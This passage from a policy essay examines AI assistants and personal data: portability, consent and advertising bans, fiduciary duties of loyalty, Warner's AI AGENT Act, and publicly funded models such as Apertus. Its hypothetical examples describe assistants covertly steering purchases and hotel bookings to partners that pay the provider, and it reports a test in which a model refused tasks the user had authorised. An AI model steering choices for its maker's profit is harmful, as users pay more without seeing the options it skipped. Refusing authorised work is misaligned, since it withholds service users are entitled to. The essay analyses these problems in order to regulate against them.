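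| Data the agent had | Familiar interests | New interests |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube only | 61.5% | 45.3% |
| YouTube, Google searches, Amazon and Twitter/X | 64.6% | 58.3% |

The percentages are the share of videos that people wanted to watch. The gain was about four times as large for new interests as for familiar ones, which makes sense because someone who has just bought running shoes may not yet have watched a video about marathons. The study had 15 participants, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger one. Suggesting a video is also much easier for an assistant than running an errand.

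Wang's team warns that this could make surveillance worse. If people give their combined history to a cloud assistant, its provider will know more about them than any platform did before. Even in the study, participants kept the raw files on their own computers and removed identifying details, but still used Anthropic's cloud-based Claude models to process what remained.

European law now treats similar combinations of personal data very differently depending on who makes them. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act generally stops Google from combining personal data across its main services without the user's consent, but the same user can spend an afternoon downloading their data from Google, Amazon and Meta and giving it to OpenAI.

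The team replies that its agents will eventually run on people's own devices, with confidential computing for tasks those devices can't handle. Running locally is plausible for searching old purchases and messages, which a laptop can already do. It is less certain for reasoning about years of these records at once, because home computers process long texts slowly.

*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that EU rights still treat data as something that moves from one company to another, which serves the companies more than their users. It proposes that people gather their data in a secure space of their own, and that AI applications come to the data there. Co-author Paulius Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this approach, but the argument fits the evidence from the import tools, which all move data from one provider's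 servers to another's.

### Consent, opt-outs, bans and privilege

Even when data is stored on a provider's servers, the law can restrict what the provider does with it. The table shows the main ways to do this as of late 2026.

| Limit | Examples in law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: the provider must ask first | EU, for combining data across a gatekeeper's main services and for the most intrusive advertising | People approve requests without thinking |
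| Opt-out: the user must object | EU, for direct marketing; California, for advertising based on activity across different companies' services | Most people leave the default alone |
| Ban: the user's agreement makes no difference | Utah, for advertising based on what people type into mental-health chatbots; a broader bill is before the US Senate | Removes a source of money for free services |
| Privilege: courts cannot demand the chats | US, only where an existing legal protection happens to apply | Does not restrict the provider's own use |

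The EU's draft guidelines suggest that a gatekeeper may not need consent to choose an ad using approximate location, language and topics the user has actively provided. It may need consent if it uses large amounts of varied data, or data that reveals something sensitive such as an illness. By analogy, an assistant could probably show a tent ad beside a question about tents without asking for consent, but not an ad based on a year of stored memory.

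Companies can make it costly to refuse consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either let it combine their data or pay for the service. The fine was about half a day of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue, so the order to change the practice probably mattered more.

In the US, an opt-out from AI training is mostly a setting that companies choose to offer and can move, rename or remove. A ban on training with users' data avoids these problems because companies can't design a screen that persuades users to waive it.

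A privilege for chats would address a different fear, that a court will read them. US courts have so far relied on older doctrines. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended lawyer-client privilege to an outside expert helping a lawyer advise a client. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, argues that the ruling against Heppner leaves room for a similar result when a lawyer tells a client to use an AI system. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal court in Colorado protected litigation material prepared with AI, but set conditions on how AI could be used with confidential documents in the case.

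These decisions protect people in a lawsuit, but not someone who tells an assistant about a debt or an affair. A general privilege would keep that person's chats out of court, but it would also shield the chats of someone who used an assistant to plan a fraud. It wouldn't stop the provider from reading the chats for advertising, so it would be an odd first choice for anyone mainly worried about the provider.

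### Information fiduciaries

Restricting data would not stop every kind of disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The maker has not sold or leaked the user's data, but a human agent who chose a seller this way would have broken the duty of loyalty.

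Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a duty of this kind for technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, is legally required to act for another person's benefit. Patients have to tell doctors private things, cannot easily judge how doctors use that information, and depend on their advice. Balkin argued that people are in much the same position with online companies, which know a great deal about them, reveal little in return and invite their trust. He concluded that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. They could still make money from data and advertising, but could not use what they know to manipulate or betray their users. Balkin also meant the idea to help reconcile such rules with the First Amendment, which protects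 much use of information as speech but allows the state to stop a lawyer from publishing a client's secrets.

The legal scholars Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their first objection is that directors already owe a duty to the corporation and its shareholders, which can conflict with a duty to users. A doctor can usually earn a living by treating patients well, but a company that sells advertising earns more when it collects more data and holds people's attention longer. A real duty of loyalty would threaten the company's main source of income, so Khan and Pozen expected courts and companies to settle for a weak one.

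They also objected that the proposal accepts the dominance of a few companies and tries to make them behave better. A company with the respectable status of a fiduciary might resist being broken up more easily, and lawmakers might feel they had dealt with the problem.

The shareholder objection is weaker legally than economically. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute could require them to put users first. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note that duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders in healthcare and finance, and sometimes override them. But a statute would not remove the temptation to put income ahead of users, and the strength of that temptation depends on who pays the provider. A provider funded by $20 subscriptions gives up little by being loyal, while one that plans to rely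 on a share of purchases, as Meta does with Muse, would have to keep resisting the temptation.

### A hotel that pays commission

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel in Chicago for two nights at under $200 a night. The Lakeside costs $190 a night and pays the assistant's provider a 10% commission. The Corner costs $165, has better reviews and pays no commission. The assistant books the Lakeside. The provider earns $38, and the user spends $50 more on a hotel with worse reviews.

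Portability would let the user leave if she knew she had a reason to. A ban on secondary uses of data would not apply, since the assistant used her data only to make the booking. She would learn about the payment, but not about the Corner, from a notice that the provider "may earn commission". Genasci Smith and her co-authors argue that disclosure is not enough, partly because users may never see the options an agent passed over. They would still require disclosure, but also forbid providers from steering users towards partners in ways that materially harm those users. The Lakeside booking breaks that rule and closely resembles their example of steering.

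If both hotels cost $165 and the Lakeside is nearer to her meeting, the provider can take its disclosed commission without being disloyal. The difficult cases fall between these two. If the Lakeside costs $5 more and is ten minutes nearer, an honest human agent might choose either, so a single booking can't prove that the commission influenced the choice.

An auditor would have to look at many bookings. One method is to rerun the same requests with the commission moved to the other hotel and see how often the answer changes. This would catch an assistant that considers the commission when it answers, but not one that learned during training to favour the partner hotels, so the auditor would also need to compare the assistant's choices with an independent ranking. Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for audits because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, users cannot see this kind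 of harm and each loses too little to sue over.

A provider that takes the same percentage from every hotel has no reason to prefer a partner, but it still earns more from an expensive room than from a cheap one. A flat monthly fee from the user removes both incentives.

### Loyalty by contract

Companies could accept such duties without waiting for a law. Greenwood compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms mostly make users, including those who pay, bear the risk of relying on the product. Even the user agreement of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

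Greenwood wrote the report for Loyal Agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes the project as a collaboration with Consumer Reports to build and test agents that serve the consumer. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* gives the example of a travel-booking agent that resists hidden kickbacks. According to *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, Consumer Reports has also talked with the GliaNet Alliance about how to create market pressure for loyal agents, and the alliance has a voluntary pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries.

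Greenwood writes the duties into a contract and checks whether an agent follows them. For example, the contract forbids the agent from letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. A second file sets out what the user allows, such as spending limits and approved sellers. Greenwood gave both to GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and tested it in 47 situations.

The model passed every test of whether a seller's payment affected its choice, but only three of the 47 situations included such a payment. In the 40 consumer situations, an AI judge approved 33 of the model's responses. Some of the others failed because the model was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorised. The results show that a model can follow duties spelled out in its instructions, but they are little evidence of how it would behave if a provider left those duties out or trained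 it to favour partners.

Legal software shows that contracts of this kind can work commercially. According to Greenwood, vendors often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent because the firm could not otherwise use their software safely. The eight-person company could make its customers the same promise and charge for it, which might be one of the few advantages a small company has over Meta.

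### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would make loyalty compulsory. He introduced it on July 21, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June discussion draft forbids an assistant to benefit itself at the user's expense and bans the use of a user's data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users cannot waive these protections, whereas the Stanford brief would allow advertising and training with informed consent. Warner's version is safer for people who click "agree" without reading, but it prevents a well-informed user from trading data for a free service.

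The draft combines these duties with a right of access. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users' chosen assistants shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the users. This would largely settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. A platform could set security standards and charge a reasonable fee for heavy use, but an assistant's provider could appeal to the FTC. The independent bodies that certify assistants could not get most of their revenue from any single provider or platform. This is better than the arrangement on Android, where Google can approve its rivals' certifiers.

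In return, providers would have to register with the FTC, and the June draft counts a person who runs an assistant only for themselves as a provider. Someone running OpenClaw on a home computer would therefore have to register before using the new access. The FTC could let people self-certify, but registration is a strange burden to place on personal use.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify who pays when an assistant misunderstands an instruction or is manipulated by a prompt injection. Tech Policy Press observes that some of what the bill depends on does not exist yet. The bill shows that American lawmakers are considering far more than the sixth premise allows for, but it is still in committee and does not yet protect anyone.

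### Where privacy and competition pull apart

The same duty can reduce surveillance and leave consolidation untouched, or make one worse while improving the other.

| Duty | Surveillance | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Portability to another cloud assistant | Increases, since another company gets a copy | Falls |
| Portability to a device assistant | Falls, if the user deletes the old copy | Falls |
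| Consent and opt-outs | Fall for people who use them | Little change |
| Ban on secondary uses | Falls for everyone | Uncertain |
| Privilege for chats | Less exposure to courts, not to the provider | Little change |
| Duty of loyalty | Less misuse, but not necessarily less collection | Uncertain |

A ban on secondary uses would help companies that charge subscriptions, because rivals could no longer fund free assistants with advertising based on users' data. But Meta could still fund Muse with advertising revenue from Facebook and Instagram, while a new company with no other income could not offer a free assistant.

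A duty of loyalty could similarly strengthen large companies. If people believe that the law makes Google loyal, they may give it their mail, health records and bank accounts with less hesitation, and a small competitor would lose its best argument for choosing it instead. Compliance would also cost small companies more per customer. Suppose audits and records cost $100,000 a year. A company with 5,000 customers would pay $20 per customer, more than one month of the $15 subscription, while one with 10 million would pay a cent. Lighter requirements for small firms would reduce the difference, and people who run an assistant only for themselves could be exempt, since they have no reason to act against their own interests.

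## Public and non-profit provision of models and assistants

The sixth premise covers public money as well as law, because governments can also pay for an alternative to the platforms. Public money has already produced a language model that anyone can use for free, but not yet an assistant that can carry out tasks such as rebooking a dentist appointment.

### From a supercomputer to an assistant

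Government spending on AI may go to research computers, open models, the hosting of those models or finished assistants, but most people can use only the last two.

| What the money pays for | Example | Who can use it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Research computer | Alps, in Lugano, with nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips | Researchers whose projects win time on it |
| Open model | Apertus, trained on Alps | People and organisations with enough hardware and some skill |
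| Hosting | The Public AI Inference Utility, which runs Apertus on computers that partners donate | Anyone with a web browser |
| Finished assistant | No government appears to offer one yet | |

Publicly hosted models are not always open to the public. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which owns the Alps supercomputer, is starting an inference service for the model, but only for the centre's own users. A host that serves everyone supplies the model and the computers that run it, but someone still has to provide the browser, the stored memory and the connections to mail and calendars, and deal with security breaches.

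### The case for a public option

Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have argued for public AI since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they propose that public institutions build and run models under democratic control, alongside those of private companies. They want these models to set a baseline that companies must meet or beat. If a free public assistant did not profile its users for advertising, a company that did would have to offer something better to keep its customers. The public service would not need most of the market for this to work, but it would have to be good enough for people to consider switching. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier adds that a public option could guarantee everyone access, as public roads and the postal service do.

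Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Schneier and his co-author object that a government with a large stake in AI companies would profit from their growth and so have a reason to relax the rules on them. They point to Norway, whose oil investments do not seem to have made oil companies greener. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and spend public money on separate models. They also warn against "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. They say that big technology companies use the idea to sell to governments and that it doesn't guarantee public control. A country could spend a great deal on a domestic data centre while its citizens still had only the same few assistants to choose from.

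Public AI, the non-profit behind the Inference Utility, compares AI to highways, water and electricity, and also speaks of public libraries or a BBC for AI, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*. The comparison explains why a state might pay for something companies also sell. It works less well for upkeep, because language models become outdated much faster than roads do, and one from 2024 is already far behind.

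### Apertus

Apertus is the best test of public provision so far. Researchers at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It is fully open, meaning the team published the training data, code and methods as well as the parameters.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training the language model Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. They used only openly available data. If a website had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, they also removed its pages from older collections. Their training method made the model much less likely to repeat passages word for word, even those it had seen 128 times.

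#### What it cost

According to Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, the final training run took 6 million hours of chip time and the whole project perhaps 10 million. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) price this at $6 to $10 an hour, or $36 million to $100 million in total. That may be too high. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed for similar chips, the total would be $12 million to $20 million. The team paid neither amount because the state already owned the computer and granted the time. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed less.

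#### How good it is

LLMBase's *Model Comparison* compares the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since replaced with better models.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 27.2% | 93.5% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 25.9% | 75.9% |
| Support tasks that need tools (TAU-bench v2) | 12.9% | 93.9% |
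| Hard command-line tasks (TerminalBench Hard) | 0.0% | 60.6% |

The science questions have four answer choices each, so Apertus did little better than guessing. It also trails much smaller open-weight models on the support tasks, which are the closest to running errands. Qwen3 14B, for example, solved 34.5% of the tasks in what appears to be the same test.

For Apertus 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, the team trained the existing models on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The models can now process images and sound and handle texts four times as long. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports gains on nearly every benchmark and says that the smaller model follows instructions better than every model it was compared with, including open-weight ones. The paper also concedes that fully open models still trail open-weight ones overall.

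Apertus is still weak at using tools. The new version can reason at length before it answers, but it can't call tools in that mode, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. An assistant that compares train times and then buys a ticket needs both reasoning and tools. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes Apertus for translation, says it does not yet match other open-weight models on multi-step tasks (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

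Binaghi's colleague Federico Magnolfi thinks Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, told the software company ti&m that fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones, which are a few months behind the best closed ones. The scores in the table fit Magnolfi's estimate better, though Jaggi's may be true of the best fully open models.

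The team's strict rules on data probably explain only part of the lag. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also publishes its training data. Sanders and Schneier note that its OLMo2 model scored about 8% higher than Apertus on two standard tests with less than half as many parameters. However, OLMo2 relied on Google and Nvidia for computing power. The Swiss team has also missed some of its dates. Schlag had hoped to release version 1.5 in the spring. Jaggi expected an entirely new model towards the end of 2026, but the official plan now gives 2027.

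#### How people can use it

Public AI, a non-profit, lets anyone chat with the smaller Apertus 1.5 model on its website without a login, and with the larger one after signing in (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). People can also download the models. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller one takes up 4 GB, so it fits on an ordinary laptop, while the larger one needs 35 GB. Apertus is also an option in Lumo, Proton's commercial chatbot.

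So far, organisations have used Apertus more visibly than individuals have. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus, which helps its migration office handle personal papers without sending them to a commercial provider. The news site Bajour runs it on its own hardware to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL. The digital agency Liip has tested it for answering citizens' questions about Zurich but hasn't used it for clients, mainly because its answers still stray from the source documents.

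Someone in Ticino whose residence papers are processed with Apertus benefits from public AI without using a chatbot, but Apertus doesn't give them an alternative to Muse. Its developers say they weren't trying to build one, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's user community, calls Apertus a foundation that others can adapt rather than a rival to ChatGPT.

### Singapore and Spain

AI Singapore, a government initiative, has developed its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages since 2023. It trained the first ones from scratch, on a small scale. Most of its newer models are adapted from open-weight models by Google and Alibaba, which gave Singapore better results for its money but left it dependent on two large companies whose training data it can't inspect. It has since also adapted Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that knowing exactly what data went into a model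 matters for research, but that giving up some data also makes the model less capable.

Like Switzerland, Spain has a public model, ALIA, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained with a focus on the country's co-official languages, such as Catalan and Basque. It was poorly received in January 2025, and an improved version followed that December. Public AI also hosts ALIA, along with the European model EuroLLM, on Intel processors in Amazon's cloud, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes*. A small public model in a language that companies neglect may be worth having even if it is poor at carrying out tasks for users. A Basque speaker who wants an assistant will probably still need one that runs on a larger model.

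### Donors and subscribers

*Policy 101* (Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir) counts non-profit organisations as providers of public AI, which makes sense because few governments run user-friendly websites. The clearest example is a non-profit called Public AI, which gets its money from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, and its computing power from CSCS, Amazon, the cloud company CUDO and the national programmes of Australia, Germany and Singapore. Public AI says its service attracted more than 15,000 users in its first week, in September 2025. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users a week.

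Hosting on this scale is cheap. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* describes a single server with eight Nvidia chips that could serve tens of thousands of people during the launch. At $2 per chip per hour, such a server costs about $140,000 a year. Funding it over the long term is harder because donors can leave. Public AI has said it will consider subscriptions, charges for use and advertising. Advertising would give it some of the incentives that its users came to avoid.

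Mozilla's support has a similar weakness. For years, Mozilla has earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in its Firefox browser. One of the main donors to public AI therefore depends on a company that public AI is meant to counterbalance.

Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, says that its users have been its only source of funds since 2014 and that a non-profit foundation oversees it. Its chatbot Lumo runs on open models, keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats so that only the user can read them. While Lumo is writing an answer, though, users rely on Proton's promise to keep their chats private. Proton doesn't say how many people use Lumo or what it earns, so it's hard to know whether Lumo covers its own costs or Proton's email customers subsidize it.

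Lumo also gives Apertus user feedback, which public money hasn't bought. Since September 2026, people who pick Apertus in Lumo can choose to send feedback on its answers to the researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI get such feedback from hundreds of millions of users, and Schlag calls it the one ingredient that open models have lacked. Apertus will get far less of it, but only from people who have agreed to send it.

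### What a million users would cost

If a public body hosted an assistant for 1 million people who each used 30,000 tokens a day, they would use about 11 trillion tokens a year (1,000,000 × 30,000 × 365). At 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $3.3 million a year.

Actual prices range from well below 30 cents to well above it. The table counts the 30,000 tokens as writing and adds eight times as many for reading, the ratio used earlier for home machines. Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* lists the smaller Apertus at 11 cents per million tokens, averaged over reading and writing. ModelCompare's *Apertus v1.5 70B* lists the Swiss host Infomaniak's prices for the larger Apertus as 87 cents per million tokens read and $3.10 per million written. For Qwen3 14B, the table uses the November price.

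| Model | Writing only, per year | Writing and reading, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | $1.2 million | $10.8 million |
| Qwen3 14B | $2.4 million | $11.2 million |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | $33.9 million | $110 million |

A large public host could probably run the 70-billion-parameter model for much less than Infomaniak charges. Infomaniak's price is about six times what Erdil estimates it costs to generate text with a model of that size when batching keeps the servers full.

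The other costs depend on assumptions:

- 30 engineers and security staff at $200,000 each cost $6 million a year;
- if each user needs help once a year, at $5 a time, support costs $5 million;
- if the public body trains its own model with 10 million hours of chip time a year, it pays $20 million at $2 an hour or $100 million at $10.

A service that runs Qwen3 14B and does no training would therefore cost about $22 per user per year. Running the smaller Apertus and paying the lower price for training would cost about $42. Running the larger Apertus at Infomaniak's prices and paying the higher price for training would cost about $221, close to the $240 that ChatGPT Plus costs for a much better model. With 10 million users, the higher price for training would add only $10 per user.

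These figures exclude fraud losses and the cost of the workspace where an assistant opens a browser and signs in to websites. Even if those costs doubled the total, a medium-sized country could afford it. The sixth premise is therefore wrong about what governments could spend, though it accurately describes their spending so far.

### Would people use it, and should they?

The most obvious objection is that public models are worse, but Sanders and Schneier argue that the gap matters less than benchmarks suggest. They cite an analysis in which people preferred the model with a 20% higher knowledge score only 67% of the time, and estimate that someone comparing Apertus with GPT-5 might prefer Apertus's answer a third of the time. The estimate is believable for a recipe or a letter to a landlord, but errands either succeed or fail, and a model that completes 13% of support tasks isn't much use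 for them.

A public host doesn't have to use a public model. It could run the best open-weight model it can find, as Singapore has largely done, and offer a decent assistant within months. It may be most sensible to host open-weight models now and keep funding Apertus in case companies or governments cut off the supply.

Surveillance is a more serious worry. Someone who distrusts Meta with their mail may distrust a ministry more, because a ministry can also tax, prosecute or deport them. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Schneier and Sanders concede that the US government is far from perfect at protecting people's data, but they consider it riskier to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) add that voters can at least remove a government. That offers little reassurance to asylum seekers, who can't vote, or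 to people whose views are unpopular with the majority.

It would be safer for the state to pay for the model and let others host it. A copy of Apertus on someone's laptop or on Proton's servers sends nothing to the Swiss government, although people who download the official version have to give the researchers an email address. If a public body does host an assistant, it could use confidential computing so that its own staff can't read the chats.

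Keeping politicians at a distance also weakens the claim that public AI is under democratic control. The Apertus team itself wrote the charter that guides the model's behaviour, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with it. Sanders and Schneier observe that the researchers don't want political direction. That independence seems worth more than closer oversight by whichever party is in power, because people may ask the model about elections and immigration.

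A good public assistant that protects privacy could still fail because people keep using the one already on their phone. It differs here from the BBC, which anyone with a television could watch without the manufacturer's permission. An assistant needs Google's or Apple's permission to read the screen or respond to its name. The European Commission's Android order should help from August 2027, but only in the EU, which does not include Switzerland. Making the public assistant free won't be enough to attract users either, because Muse and Gemini already have free versions.

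Governments can reach people in ways a startup can't. They run schools, libraries and tax offices, and they can adopt a public model for their own work first, as Ticino's administration did. People would have a reason to try an assistant that could fill in a tax return or renew a residence permit using records the state already holds, and neither Meta nor OpenAI could easily offer the same.
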